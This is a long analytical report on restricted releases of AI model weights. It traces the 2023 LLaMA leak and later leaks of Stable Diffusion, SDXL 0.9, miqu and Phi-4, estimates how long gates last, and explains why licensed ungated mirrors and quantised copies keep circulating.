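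Meta disabled the link within about two hours. An earlier copy of *llama-dl* includes Presser's notes from that night, apparently 4–5 March. He reported the link dead at 2:43 am US Central time, and by 3:58 am he had put a full copy of the model on a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. Otherwise, he would have owed thousands of dollars if the copy became popular. His announcement got more than 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model, though he had no count.

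Meta also sent takedown requests to sites hosting copies, but these couldn't recall the torrent.

### Who leaked the weights?

The link in the torrent is the best public evidence about where the files came from. Meta reviewed each application and sent a link to the applicants it approved. Presser, who posted his full interview with The Verge as shawwn (2023), said he didn't think the leaker worked for Meta. He said the company had sent a link to someone who chose to share the files.

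That is the most likely explanation, but an approved applicant could also have forwarded the link to the leaker, or the leaker could have got into an applicant's email. An applicant could also have lied on the form. A leaker who used someone else's link might not have belonged to any of the groups Meta had invited to apply.

Analytics India Magazine reported that Meta had put a "unique identifier code" in the model to catch leakers, and that llamanon had left it in the leaked copy. Presser's account suggests that the code was just the download link, which llamanon had forgotten to remove from a script packaged with the weights.

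The leaked weights themselves show little sign of a hidden mark. The Verge reported that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked version with the official one and found they matched. If Meta had altered each recipient's copy, the two versions should have differed, provided he compared the complete files.

Meta could probably have traced the link to an application. Presser assumed that the company had a list of the links it had sent and said he would be "shocked" if nobody checked it. Meta acted quickly against the link, which shows that it could at least identify which one to block. But the name on the application might not have been that of the person who posted the torrent.

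Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the origin of the leak. The Verge, Vice and CyberScoop named no suspect and reported no penalty. Two US senators who wrote to Meta about the leak three months later didn't mention a known culprit either.

### Meta's defence and the senators' letter

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement to Vice, quoted in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the company said it had shared LLaMA in the same way as its earlier language models. It acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but said its release strategy "allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported that Meta also said it would not give up open research. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that the company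 would keep sharing LLaMA with approved researchers.

"Tried" understated what had happened, since anyone could already download the weights. Meta also didn't explain what further vetting would achieve. On 3 March, a GitHub user had argued that Meta should drop the form because it now only encouraged people to use the torrent, where they didn't have to agree to anything. The form still gave Meta a record of the people who wanted to use the model lawfully.

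On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak (U.S. Senate, 2023). They accepted that open models can help researchers find and fix weaknesses, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could harm competition. But they argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" and appeared not to have done any meaningful risk assessment. They also seemed to doubt that the leak troubled Meta much, noting that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

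To show the danger, the senators described asking ChatGPT and LLaMA to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money. ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. This is a fair criticism of LLaMA's lack of safeguards, but it applies equally to the copies Meta gave to approved researchers. The leak only gave the same model to people Meta hadn't approved.

Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After 'Leak'* (2023), said that Meta's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal". Outsiders could not easily check this. Meta had published its number of approvals and some of its criteria for OPT-175B, but the senators had to ask for both for LLaMA. In nine questions, with answers due by 15 June, they also asked what Meta had done to prevent redistribution and track misuse, and whether it had considered offering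 researchers an API or a restricted environment on its own servers, but not who had leaked the weights.

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach", according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open-source*. That response didn't address the senators' questions. Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 with much lighter screening than it had used for LLaMA.

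### What people did with the weights

Many early users were disappointed with LLaMA. Presser blamed Meta's sample code, which chose words too randomly and did nothing to prevent repetition. He changed the settings and shared his version on 7 March. He thought its output was close to GPT-3's, but he based this mainly on conversations about Star Trek.

Other users worked on reducing the hardware LLaMA needed. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing demands would be the "number one constraint" on using the model. Within days, people had greatly reduced those demands, mostly through quantisation. The table draws on Analytics India Magazine, *llama-dl*, cedrickchee's *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (2023) and Willison's *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023).

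| March 2023 | Version of LLaMA | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| About 4–5 | 7 billion weights | One Nvidia RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card |
| 5 | 65 billion weights, at 8 bits each | One rented Nvidia A100, at about $1.50 an hour |
| 9 | 4-bit copy, size not given | Graphics cards with 6 GB of memory |
| 10–11 | 7 billion, then 13 billion weights | Willison's laptop |
| 12 | Size not given | A Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer |

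Nine days after the torrent appeared, Willison was running the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA, Meta's rival to GPT-3, on his laptop. He used llama.cpp, a program that let people run LLaMA on an ordinary laptop instead of a server. Georgi Gerganov released it on 10 March and said he had hacked it together in an evening.

New models and chatbots followed almost immediately. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-weight version into a chatbot for the messaging service Discord. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, people nicknamed it BasedGPT and prompted it to produce hate speech.

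### How much depended on the leak?

Most of these projects needed a copy of the weights, but an official copy was enough. Ortega said he had downloaded his legitimately. The Stanford researchers belonged to a group that Meta had invited to apply for access, and they held back Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Some later projects published only the differences between their weights and Meta's. The llama.cpp program worked just as well with an official copy, and in April one of its contributors, Justine (2023), told new users to request access from Meta.

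An approved researcher could therefore have quantised LLaMA, run it on a laptop and fine-tuned it without any leak. The leak mattered because it gave everyone else access, including hobbyists who didn't qualify and applicants who were tired of waiting. It also spared users the work of quantising the model, since the guide by cedrickchee pointed them to torrents of weights already quantised to 4 bits. Approved researchers could make such files, but Meta treated posting them publicly as unauthorised distribution.

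It is harder to say how much the leak sped up the software. It let more people test programs, report faults and suggest fixes. But llama.cpp came out barely a week after Meta's first approvals, and LLaMA was small enough that somebody with official access would probably have tried to run it on a laptop fairly soon.

### Predictions of harm

After the leak, cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in comments quoted by CyberScoop that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so spreading more of them increased the chance that someone would find a dangerous capability in a model that was already widely available.

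Presser expected little harm. In *llama-dl*, he recalled similar warnings in 2019 about GPT-2, a much smaller OpenAI model that had caused no widespread damage. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers quoted by The Verge, were also sceptical. They wrote that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but there didn't seem to be any documented cases. They defined malicious use narrowly, excluding students' cheating, AI spam websites and error-filled AI journalism on the grounds that nobody intended these to cause harm.

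The senators had every reason to cite the worst cases they could find, but by June they had only two. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, and Stanford had taken its Alpaca chatbot offline after it gave false and troubling answers. Alpaca was a university project, so it is a poor example of the harm a leak can cause. On fraud and cybercrime, the senators wrote only that it was "easy to imagine" criminals adopting the model. BasedGPT did produce hate speech, but it came from a legitimate download.

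None of this resembles the wave of phishing that Ladish predicted. But that is weak evidence that no such phishing happened, because a scammer who runs a model privately leaves no logs with the developer, and a phishing email doesn't usually show which model wrote it. Later cases are even harder to attribute to the leak, because from July 2023 a criminal could get a better model, Llama 2, from Meta by accepting a licence. The leak therefore gave unapproved users an advantage for only about four and a half months, and the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models that Özcan and colleagues mention can't simply be blamed on the leak.

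Biderman raised a different concern, telling The Verge that ignoring the terms of a good-faith release would damage trust between companies and researchers and make people less willing to release models. Meta released Llama 2 more openly, but it is hard to know whether other companies held back models they would otherwise have shared.

### Was the gate futile, or was the model harmless?

The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream* presented the leak as a sign that restricted release doesn't work. Chris Meserole, who worked on AI policy at the Brookings Institution, went further and argued that gated release had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all". He told CyberScoop that most of the public still didn't have the model, but any malicious actor who looked for it could get it.

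After the leak, Meta's request form mainly held back people who were willing to follow the rules, and Meta had the least reason to worry about them. This is a strong objection to using a gate like Meta's against misuse.

The leak weakened Meta's control over who had the model much more than its control over commercial use, and Meta's terms still restrained some users. Stanford didn't release Alpaca's weights, and Willison predicted that LLaMA would remain mostly a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed its licence. Even Presser, who was helping people download the weights, warned them to expect Meta's lawyers if they started a paid service.

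The more reassuring interpretation is that little harm followed because LLaMA wasn't very capable. It was roughly comparable to GPT-3, a model from 2020, and Meta hadn't trained it to hold a conversation. Just over a year after the leak, Zuckerberg said that the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was nearly as powerful as the largest version of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor. Limited capability also explains the lack of visible harm better than the cost of hardware does, since that cost stopped being a barrier within days.

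Even if the leak did little damage, one recipient was enough to make the weights public, and the same would have been true of a more dangerous model. Presser himself thought that releasing models to everyone might become dangerous within the next ten years. The lack of visible harm in 2023 is therefore a poor reason to trust the same kind of gate with a much more capable model.

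## How quickly have restricted weights become public?

Restricted weights that leaked usually did so within three weeks of the developer offering them to outsiders. LLaMA leaked after six days, Stable Diffusion after at most 12 days, and Microsoft's Phi-4 after about two days. These figures cover only models that leaked, so they can't show how likely a restricted release is to leak.

### When the clock starts and stops

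For judging a gate, the time to a leak is best measured from the day the developer first offered the weights to outsiders under restrictions. Mirrors that the licence allows don't count as leaks.

Some leaks don't follow a gated release, so their timing shouldn't be averaged with LLaMA's. If a copy appears the day before a company plans to publish its weights, the company loses a day's control over timing, but there may never have been a gate. If a thief takes weights that a company keeps on its own servers, the time between training and theft depends on the company's security.

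LLaMA's weights leaked six days after the model was announced, but only about half a day after the first known downloads. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* says the 4chan post offering the smallest and largest versions appeared on a Thursday, which supports a leak date of 2 March. For most other models only the announcement date is available, so their intervals probably overstate how long the weights stayed restricted once recipients had them.

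Weights can leak only until the developer releases them publicly, so a model that stays restricted for two weeks has far less opportunity to leak than one that stays restricted for four years.

### Stable Diffusion and SDXL

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to researchers before releasing it to the public. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said that Hugging Face would host the weights for people who had been given access, and that a public release would follow soon. Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion A Model To Rival DALL E 2 With Fewer Restrictions* said readers could sign up as a "research entity" and then download the weights.

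The research licence prohibited recipients from passing on the weights, directly or indirectly, without the authors' explicit consent. Rombach and Esser replaced it with an open licence dated 22 August 2022 (*Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, 2022). Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) gives the same date for the public release.

By then, the weights had reportedly been on 4chan for several days. The AI Incident Database entry *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August and describes users making pornographic images of celebrities with the leaked model. The entry relies on a single news report, and its date may be that of the misuse rather than the leak.

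Solaiman's figure of 12 days runs from when Stability AI first offered the model on its own servers. According to the launch announcement, more than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day, so the hosted version came before the research release. If Solaiman's figure is right, the research weights stayed restricted for at most 12 days.

Stability AI tried a similar arrangement in June 2023 with SDXL 0.9, a larger image model. It asked researchers to request the weights through a Hugging Face account with an academic email address. The undated announcement refers to "this Monday, 26th June", so it was published the week before. The licence was personal to each recipient and prohibited publishing or hosting the model.

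Civitai (2023), a website where people share image models, reported in a dated log that SDXL 0.9 had leaked to torrent sites. It later crossed out that passage, apparently when Stability AI opened the weights to everyone on 9 July. On 11 July, Hugging Face again required an application, but "all applications are accepted", so the screening had become a formality within about three weeks.

Civitai mentions that testers and community creators also had early access, so one of them could have leaked the files rather than someone who passed the academic email check. It's also unclear whether the leak led Stability AI to relax the gate, since the company had already planned an open release for mid-July.

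Civitai warned that malicious files were circulating under the name of the leaked model, SDXL, and told users not to open suspicious files in the older .ckpt format, which can run hidden code when loaded. Civitai had a copy of the real model but said it would not give users access until Stability AI authorised it.

### How Mistral's model became "miqu"

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, an anonymous 4chan user, who may have been Miqu Dev, shared a link to it the same day. The model's page listed the same prompt format that Mistral, a French AI company, used for its own models.

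The model attracted attention because it performed unexpectedly well. It scored close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the model matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had released openly, in most early tests.

Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". He also linked to a version that another user had converted back to a more precise number format, which can make a model easier to fine-tune but can't recover the detail that quantisation removed. Some users suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, since the company was known for releasing models with little explanation.

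Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, gave a different explanation within days. He wrote on X that the leaker was "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked, and came from an old model that Mistral had "trained and distributed quite openly". Mistral had built that model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its full computing cluster, to start working with a few selected customers.

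Mensch didn't say when the customers received the model, but he said its main training finished the day Mistral released another model, Mistral 7B. That was 27 September 2023, so the weights stayed restricted for at most 123 days. The actual period could be much shorter, for example if the customers received the weights in December.

Mensch's mention of a watermark suggests that Mistral could recognise the file as its own, but he didn't say whether the mark was different for each customer. If it was, it was a recipient mark and could have led the company to the source. If every customer received the same mark, it would prove only that the model came from Mistral, and the company must have identified the employee some other way. Either way, the watermark didn't stop the employee from posting the model.

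Mistral's public response was mild. Mensch appears to have left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and the page was still up when VentureBeat published its report. He had little reason to object because the model was old and he was promising better ones, and he also had some reason to play down the loss. His response is a poor guide to what a company would do if someone leaked its best model.

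Checking a company's identity does little to establish whether every employee with access will keep the weights private. Mistral had picked only a few customers, which seems stricter than Meta's process for LLaMA, but each customer's staff could still copy the files.

### Copies posted before the official release

Microsoft's Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, spread even faster. Weights & Biases' *Microsoft releases Phi-4*, dated 13 December 2024, reports that Microsoft had released the model on its Azure AI Foundry platform under a research licence and planned to put it on Hugging Face the following week.

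By 15 December, other people had already put unofficial copies of Phi-4 on Hugging Face, according to Willison in *Phi-4 Technical Report*. The copies were in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Willison had found these but had not been able to work out how to get the official version through Azure.

Microsoft published Phi-4's weights on Hugging Face on 8 January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft releases full Phi-4 model with weights under MIT license* (2024). Unofficial copies had by then been available for over three weeks. The Digital Insider's *Microsoft releases Phi-4 language model on Hugging Face* quotes Microsoft engineer Shital Shah as saying that a few people had uploaded "bootlegged phi-4 weights". The copies had probably come from someone with access through Azure, but Shah didn't say who.

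Llama 3.1 405B may have leaked, but only a day before its official release, which Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* dates to 23 July 2024. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, a newsletter sent out on release day, reported that the model had "allegedly" appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan the day before. The model is far too large for ordinary computers, so if the report is right, a high running cost doesn't stop people from posting a model.

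Similar incidents occurred in 2025, but it is unclear whether outsiders obtained working weights. Shortly before OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, users of the forum Hacker News discussed a post titled "OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face". In frontpage's copy of the discussion, one person suggested replacing "leaks" with "uploads", another preferred "accidentally reveals", and the first replied "accidentally on purpose". OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* has a sample prompt that includes the line "some details about you have leaked onto the internet", but details about a model's design could have leaked without the weights.

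According to Winkler, in *Innovative and almost completely open-source*, an Nvidia employee accidentally uploaded a parent folder to Hugging Face before the company released Nemotron 3 Nano on 15 December 2025. A Reddit user spotted the folder, but Winkler doesn't say whether it contained the weights.

WizardLM 2 was a failed recall rather than a leak, though it is sometimes grouped with these cases. Microsoft researchers published the model without access restrictions in April 2024, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft deleted its LLM because it didn't get a safety test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and posted new copies. The case still shows how quickly people can copy a model that interests them.

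### Thefts and unproven leaks

NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, ran its image model as a paid service and never offered the weights for download. The usual account is that someone broke into the company's systems in early October 2022 and the weights then spread online.

Anlatan confirmed the leak in a complaint it sent to Google on 12 November 2022. The company objected to a shared programming notebook that distributed "leaked checkpoint" files for NovelAI. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a Hugging Face page about a suspected copyright infringement, reproduces the complaint, which doesn't describe how the files left the company.

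If the break-in happened as usually described, it seems to conflict with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which said there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights from a developer. The report may have required stronger confirmation, or its statement may not have been meant to cover a small company's image generator.

A break-in at an AI company doesn't always expose weights. In May 2026, the group TeamPCP stole 450 of Mistral's code repositories and threatened to leak them if nobody bought them. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) lists source code and training data among the stolen material, but not weights. Mistral confirmed a breach and said its core systems were unaffected.

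Some supposed leaks may not be real. A 2026 Hugging Face page, *numbat*, offers what its uploader, burner22, describes as an unfinished version of a future Anthropic model, in 772 files totaling 7.72 TB. As evidence, burner22 says that the name "numbat" appears in leaked Anthropic source code and that the files are consistent with one another. Neither point proves much, since anyone who had seen the code could have used the name, and a careful forger could produce consistent files. Hugging Face counted 5,846 downloads in a month, but that doesn't show the model is real, because people also download things out of curiosity.

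The evidence is stronger for three leaks. An engineer compared the leaked LLaMA weights with an official copy, Mensch confirmed the miqu leak, and Shah confirmed the Phi-4 uploads.

### The cases compared

| Model | Restricted release | First known public copy | Interval | Likely route | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | By 17 August 2022 | At most 12 days | A recipient, not identified | Stability AI; AI Incident Database |
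| NovelAI's image model | None | October 2022, by the usual account | Not applicable | Break-in | *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* |
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 2 March 2023 | 6 days | An approved applicant's download link | *Runaway LLaMA*; Tech Newsday |
| SDXL 0.9 | Week before 26 June 2023 | By 9 July 2023 | At most 20 days | A researcher, tester or creator | Stability AI; Civitai |
| miqu | 27 September 2023 or later | About 28 January 2024 | At most 123 days | A customer's employee | VentureBeat |
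| Llama 3.1 405B | None known | 22 July 2024, allegedly | One day before release | Early posting | GenAI360; Epoch AI |
| Phi-4 | About 13 December 2024 | By 15 December 2024 | About 2 days | Someone with access through Azure | Weights & Biases; Willison |
| gpt-oss | None known | Early August 2025, if weights got out | Days before release | Early upload | frontpage; OpenAI |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | None known | December 2025, if weights got out | Shortly before release | Employee's mistake | Winkler |

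Five of these models have an interval that fits the definition: Stable Diffusion, LLaMA, SDXL 0.9, miqu and Phi-4. In all five cases, the most likely source is someone the developer had given access to the weights, or someone working for a customer. Only Mistral, miqu's developer, has publicly explained who was responsible. The download link in the torrent is good evidence of how LLaMA leaked, but the routes for the other three are guesses based on who had access.

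A developer could try to prevent such leaks by approving fewer people or checking them more carefully, but neither measure would help with the other four cases in the table. NovelAI had no outside recipients to check, and screening applicants can't stop a developer's own employee from uploading the wrong folder.

In three of the five cases, the developer was about to publish the weights anyway. Stable Diffusion's official release came about five days after the reported leak, and Phi-4's came 24 days after the first sighting of unofficial copies. Stability AI opened SDXL 0.9 to everyone within days of the leak. Developers may take less care with a model they will soon publish, and recipients may feel less guilty about sharing it.

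LLaMA and miqu are better tests of a gate that a developer means to keep. *Computing* described LLaMA as the first confidential AI model from a major technology company to leak to the general public. Its weights became public after six days, and miqu's after up to 123 days. Two cases are too few to establish how long such a gate typically lasts.

### Why a list of leaks is misleading

The five intervals are about 2, 6, 12, 20 and 123 days, so the median is about 12 days. Three of the figures are upper limits, so the true median could be lower. A developer might conclude that gated weights will probably be public within two weeks.

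The calculation is flawed because it includes only models that leaked. A restricted release that hasn't leaked has lasted a known number of days so far, but nobody knows how many more it will last. Statisticians call such observations censored. Leaving them out underestimates how long weights typically stay restricted.

Neither OPT-175B nor GLM-130B, both from 2022, is known for a leak as LLaMA is. They may have leaked unnoticed, since a torrent of such an unwieldy model might have attracted little attention. AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind biology model with a small group of vetted recipients, may be another example of a restricted model without a well-known leak.

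If OPT-175B and GLM-130B have stayed restricted and unleaked until 5 December 2026, OPT-175B has lasted 1,677 days and GLM-130B at least 1,557. Adding them to the other five releases raises the median time without a leak from 12 days to 20 and lowers the share that leaked from 100% to 71%.

Nobody knows how many other restricted releases have not leaked. The next table shows how the results change with that number, assuming each of those models has already gone more than 123 days without leaking.

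| Unleaked releases added | Total releases | Leaked within 20 days | Leaked so far | Median time to a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 80% | 100% | 12 days |
| 2 | 7 | 57% | 71% | 20 days |
| 4 | 9 | 44% | 56% | 123 days |
| 10 | 15 | 27% | 33% | None yet |
| 20 | 25 | 16% | 20% | None yet |

If six or more restricted releases have not leaked, fewer than half of all the models have, so there is no median time to leak yet. The five leaks are therefore compatible with restrictions that usually fail within two weeks and with restrictions that usually hold for years. Which is true depends on how many models have not leaked, and those models were not covered in news stories.

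Another approach is to divide the total time that models spent under restriction by the number of leaks. The five leaked models were restricted for at most 163 days in total, which gives one leak for every 33 days. Adding OPT-175B and GLM-130B brings the total to at least 3,397 days, or one leak for every 679 days, which makes the estimated risk about 21 times lower.

Neither rate would make a good forecast, because both assume that every model faces the same risk every day. At one leak per 33 days, a model would have practically no chance of going as long as GLM-130B without leaking. If GLM-130B has not leaked, then either most of the risk comes in the first few weeks or some models are much more likely to leak than others.

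Hardware may explain part of the difference. Stable Diffusion needed less than 10 GB of graphics memory, and SDXL 0.9 ran on a consumer card with 8 GB. GLM-130B and OPT-175B needed several high-end graphics cards. Fewer people could use a leaked copy of the larger models, so recipients had less reason to post one. Llama 3.1 405B was larger still, but somebody allegedly posted it. It was also far more eagerly awaited, which may matter as much as hardware requirements.

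The list probably also over-represents fast leaks. People pay most attention to a new model in its first weeks, so a leak then is likely to make the news, while a copy of an old or obscure model could appear years later without anyone recording the date. Recent releases add to this bias, because a model gated in November 2026 can appear in a list compiled in early December only if it leaked within about a month.

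Counting only public copies can make a gate look more durable than it was, because a copy may circulate privately for weeks before somebody posts it where journalists or researchers notice. This is especially true if the gate was meant to keep the weights from a few determined people rather than from everyone.

A better estimate would start with a list of restricted releases that researchers drew up without knowing which had leaked. They could, for example, take every model on Hugging Face that required manual approval on a certain date, exclude those whose licences allowed reposting, and search for unauthorised copies at regular intervals. They would also need to record when developers removed the gate or withdrew the model, since a gate that lasted a month provides only that much evidence.

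## Why do ungated copies of gated models persist?

Ungated copies persist because a gate covers only one page on a model hub, and the licence often lets anyone who has the weights post them on another page. The copies also tend to be smaller or easier to use than the originals, so people keep making them, and software comes to depend on them.

### How a copy loses its gate

Making a quantised copy of a gated model takes four steps:

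1. An approved user downloads the weights.
2. The user converts them to the file format that a particular program reads.
3. The user quantises them, often from 16 bits per weight to about four.
4. The user creates a new page on a model hub and uploads the result.

Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, keeps a copy of the llama.cpp instructions for the two middle steps, each of which takes one command. Someone posting an exact copy of a model can skip both steps.

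When someone re-uploads a gated model, the new page has no gate by default. Uploaders can add one, and Hugging Face hosts a renamed copy of Llama 3.1 that asks for contact details, but most uploaders have little use for that information. The Hugging Face page for another copy, of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, only has a sentence telling visitors to go to Meta's page and "seek approval before using the model", which they can ignore without consequence.

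Hugging Face could find many of these copies and gate them too, since their pages often name the gated original as their "base model". But uploaders could leave that label out. Hugging Face could also look for files identical to the original, but this would miss quantised copies, because quantisation changes almost every number in the file.

Quantised copies are popular because they need much less memory. The smallest file in TheBloke's *Llama 2 7B GGUF* is 2.83 GB, while the same model takes up about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight. Hugging Face's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* includes Meta's measurements of a much smaller model on an Android phone. One quantised version took up 1,083 MB instead of 2,358 MB and generated text 2.6 times as fast. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 47.3 instead of 49.3. A cruder method, which Meta tried only for comparison, lowered the score to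 43.3.

Meta publishes some quantised versions itself, but other uploaders offer many more formats and sizes. For people with an ordinary laptop, the ungated copy may be the only version they can run without converting the model themselves. They may not know that the original is gated.

### What the licences allow

Meta's licences permit this copying. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets licensees distribute the model and modified versions of it. Someone who posts a copy has to:

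- include the licence agreement;
- display "Built with Llama" prominently on a related page;
- keep a notice file with Meta's copyright line;
- comply with the law and Meta's acceptable use policy.

None of these conditions requires the uploader to collect downloaders' details, check who they are or tell Meta about the copy. Under the agreement, anyone who uses or distributes any part of the model accepts the terms. That wording covers people who download from a mirror and never see Meta's form, though Meta has no record of their acceptance.

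The Llama 2 licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, already allowed redistribution with a copy of the agreement and a notice file. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* both have the newer wording, including the "Built with Llama" condition. Meta would probably not have kept the redistribution clause across releases if it were trying to keep its weights scarce, so its gate seems more likely to be a way to record the people who come to Meta directly.

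Many Llama mirrors are therefore probably lawful, if their uploaders meet the conditions. Nous Research, a group that publishes its own open models, includes Meta's licence, use policy and guide to responsible use in its mirror, *Llama-2-7b-hf*. On Oxen, another model hub, *Llama 3 2 1B Instruct* has the licence and use policy but no separate notice file among its nine files. That looks like a breach, but the uploader could fix it by adding one line of text.

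Some developers have banned redistribution altogether. Stability AI did so in its research licences for Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9, so no public copy could be lawful until the company changed those terms. The ban had some effect on SDXL 0.9, since Civitai held back its copy, but the files still reached torrent sites.

Meta made takedown requests for the first LLaMA, but *llama 30b GGUF*, a Hugging Face page with quantised copies of the second-largest LLaMA, was still up in July 2026, more than three years after the leak. The page also points to a model described there as Meta's original, unquantised version. The quantised files use a format from late August 2023. By then Meta had released Llama 2 on looser terms and probably had little interest in pursuing copies of an older model.

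A ban on redistribution can keep a model off sites whose operators want to stay on good terms with developers. It does much less to stop anonymous uploaders, and it works only while the developer is willing to enforce it.

### Copies on release day

Copies of Llama 2 appeared on Hugging Face on 18 July 2023, the day Meta released it. TheBloke (2023) uploaded quantised versions of the smallest model that day as *Llama-2-7B-GGML*, along with the licence files, and anonymous4chan (2023) uploaded a copy in standard formats as *llama-2-7b*. In *Llama 2 7b hf* (2023), the hosting company Featherless gives the same date for Nous Research's mirror.

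Documentation for popular software soon directed people to these copies. In April 2023, a contributor to llama.cpp told new users to request the first LLaMA from Meta. In July, *Obtaining LLaMA 2 instructions* (niansa, 2023) proposed documentation for Llama 2 that dropped a warning about sharing the weights and linked to TheBloke's quantised copies. Two reviewers had approved the change by 28 July, ten days after the model's release.

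Established organizations have also been involved in redistributing gated models. TheBloke's pages credit a grant from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Mozilla, best known for the Firefox browser, has repackaged Llama. Its *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* combines the weights and the program that runs them in one file, which users can download with a one-line command that doesn't include an access token.

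Unsloth, which makes software for fine-tuning models, was as quick as TheBloke. Unsloth's *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct* (2024) shows that it uploaded the weights on 25 September 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.2. Unsloth has a business reason to keep its mirrors ungated, since users would otherwise have to wait for Meta's approval before fine-tuning a model. Unsloth's *Llama 3.2 1B*, the page for the base model, advertises free notebooks in which a beginner adds some data, clicks "Run All" and gets a fine-tuned model.

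The mirrors also give access to people whose applications have stalled or been rejected. The applicant in *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending* had also tried Meta's website, got an error, and decided to use Unsloth's copies for now. The user who had suggested those copies knew of someone else who was still waiting and another person, in the EU, whom Meta had turned down.

### Which page do people download from?

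Most downloads of the full-precision Llama 3.2 1B still seem to come from Meta's gated page. The table compares Meta's copy with two that users can download without giving contact details or getting approval.

| Page | Gate | Downloads in the previous month | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original | Yes | 1,456,455 | 27 August 2026 |
| Unsloth's copy | None shown | 120,955 | 8 September 2026 |
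| Nous Research's *Llama 3.2 1B* | None shown | 28,654 | 27 July 2026 |

The two copies together had 149,609 downloads, about 9% of the total for all three pages. The monthly periods don't match exactly, but the true share for ungated copies is probably higher because other copies exist.

The 91% figure is a share of downloads, many of them probably automatic, so it doesn't measure the share of users who went through the gate. Meta's page is still very heavily used despite the gate. Developers who already have a token have no particular reason to switch to an ungated copy, and many tutorials and programs use the official name.

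Other copies are downloaded more often. Unsloth's *Llama 3.2 1B Instruct* (2024), a copy of the version that Meta trained to follow instructions, was downloaded 390,823 times in the month to 24 August 2026. Nous Research's *Meta Llama 3 8B* was downloaded 251,431 times in the month to 26 August, more than two years after Meta released that model. Programs that load a model from one of these copies will keep doing so even if Meta tightens access to its own page or deletes it.

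People also re-upload ungated copies. One Hugging Face page repeats Unsloth's advertising, apparently because the uploader took the files from Unsloth. The page had only 171 monthly downloads in September 2026, but it would remain available if Unsloth's page disappeared.

Quantised copies can get more downloads than the original. Longpre and colleagues ranked the most downloaded models among those created between August 2024 and August 2025. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct made the top ten, with 1.0% of downloads. Meta's own page for the model did not make the top ten, even though Meta released the model during that period and tenth place required only about 0.8%. The copy was in a format for running models in web browsers and on phones, so many of its users may have been visitors to a website that downloaded the model for them. Those visitors would not have seen Meta's form, and a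 website that required each of them to get Meta's approval would have lost most of them.

### How much repackaging is there?

A few specialist accounts now supply a large part of what people download from Hugging Face. One of them, lmstudio-community, repackages other developers' models for LM Studio, a desktop program that runs them locally. In Longpre and colleagues' data, it had 16.4% of downloads of models created in the latest year, up from a 4.0% share over the whole period since 2020. DeepSeek, which trains its own models, came second in the latest year with 9.6%.

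Quantisation accounts for much of this growth. In the researchers' sample of popular models, quantised ones made up 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025.

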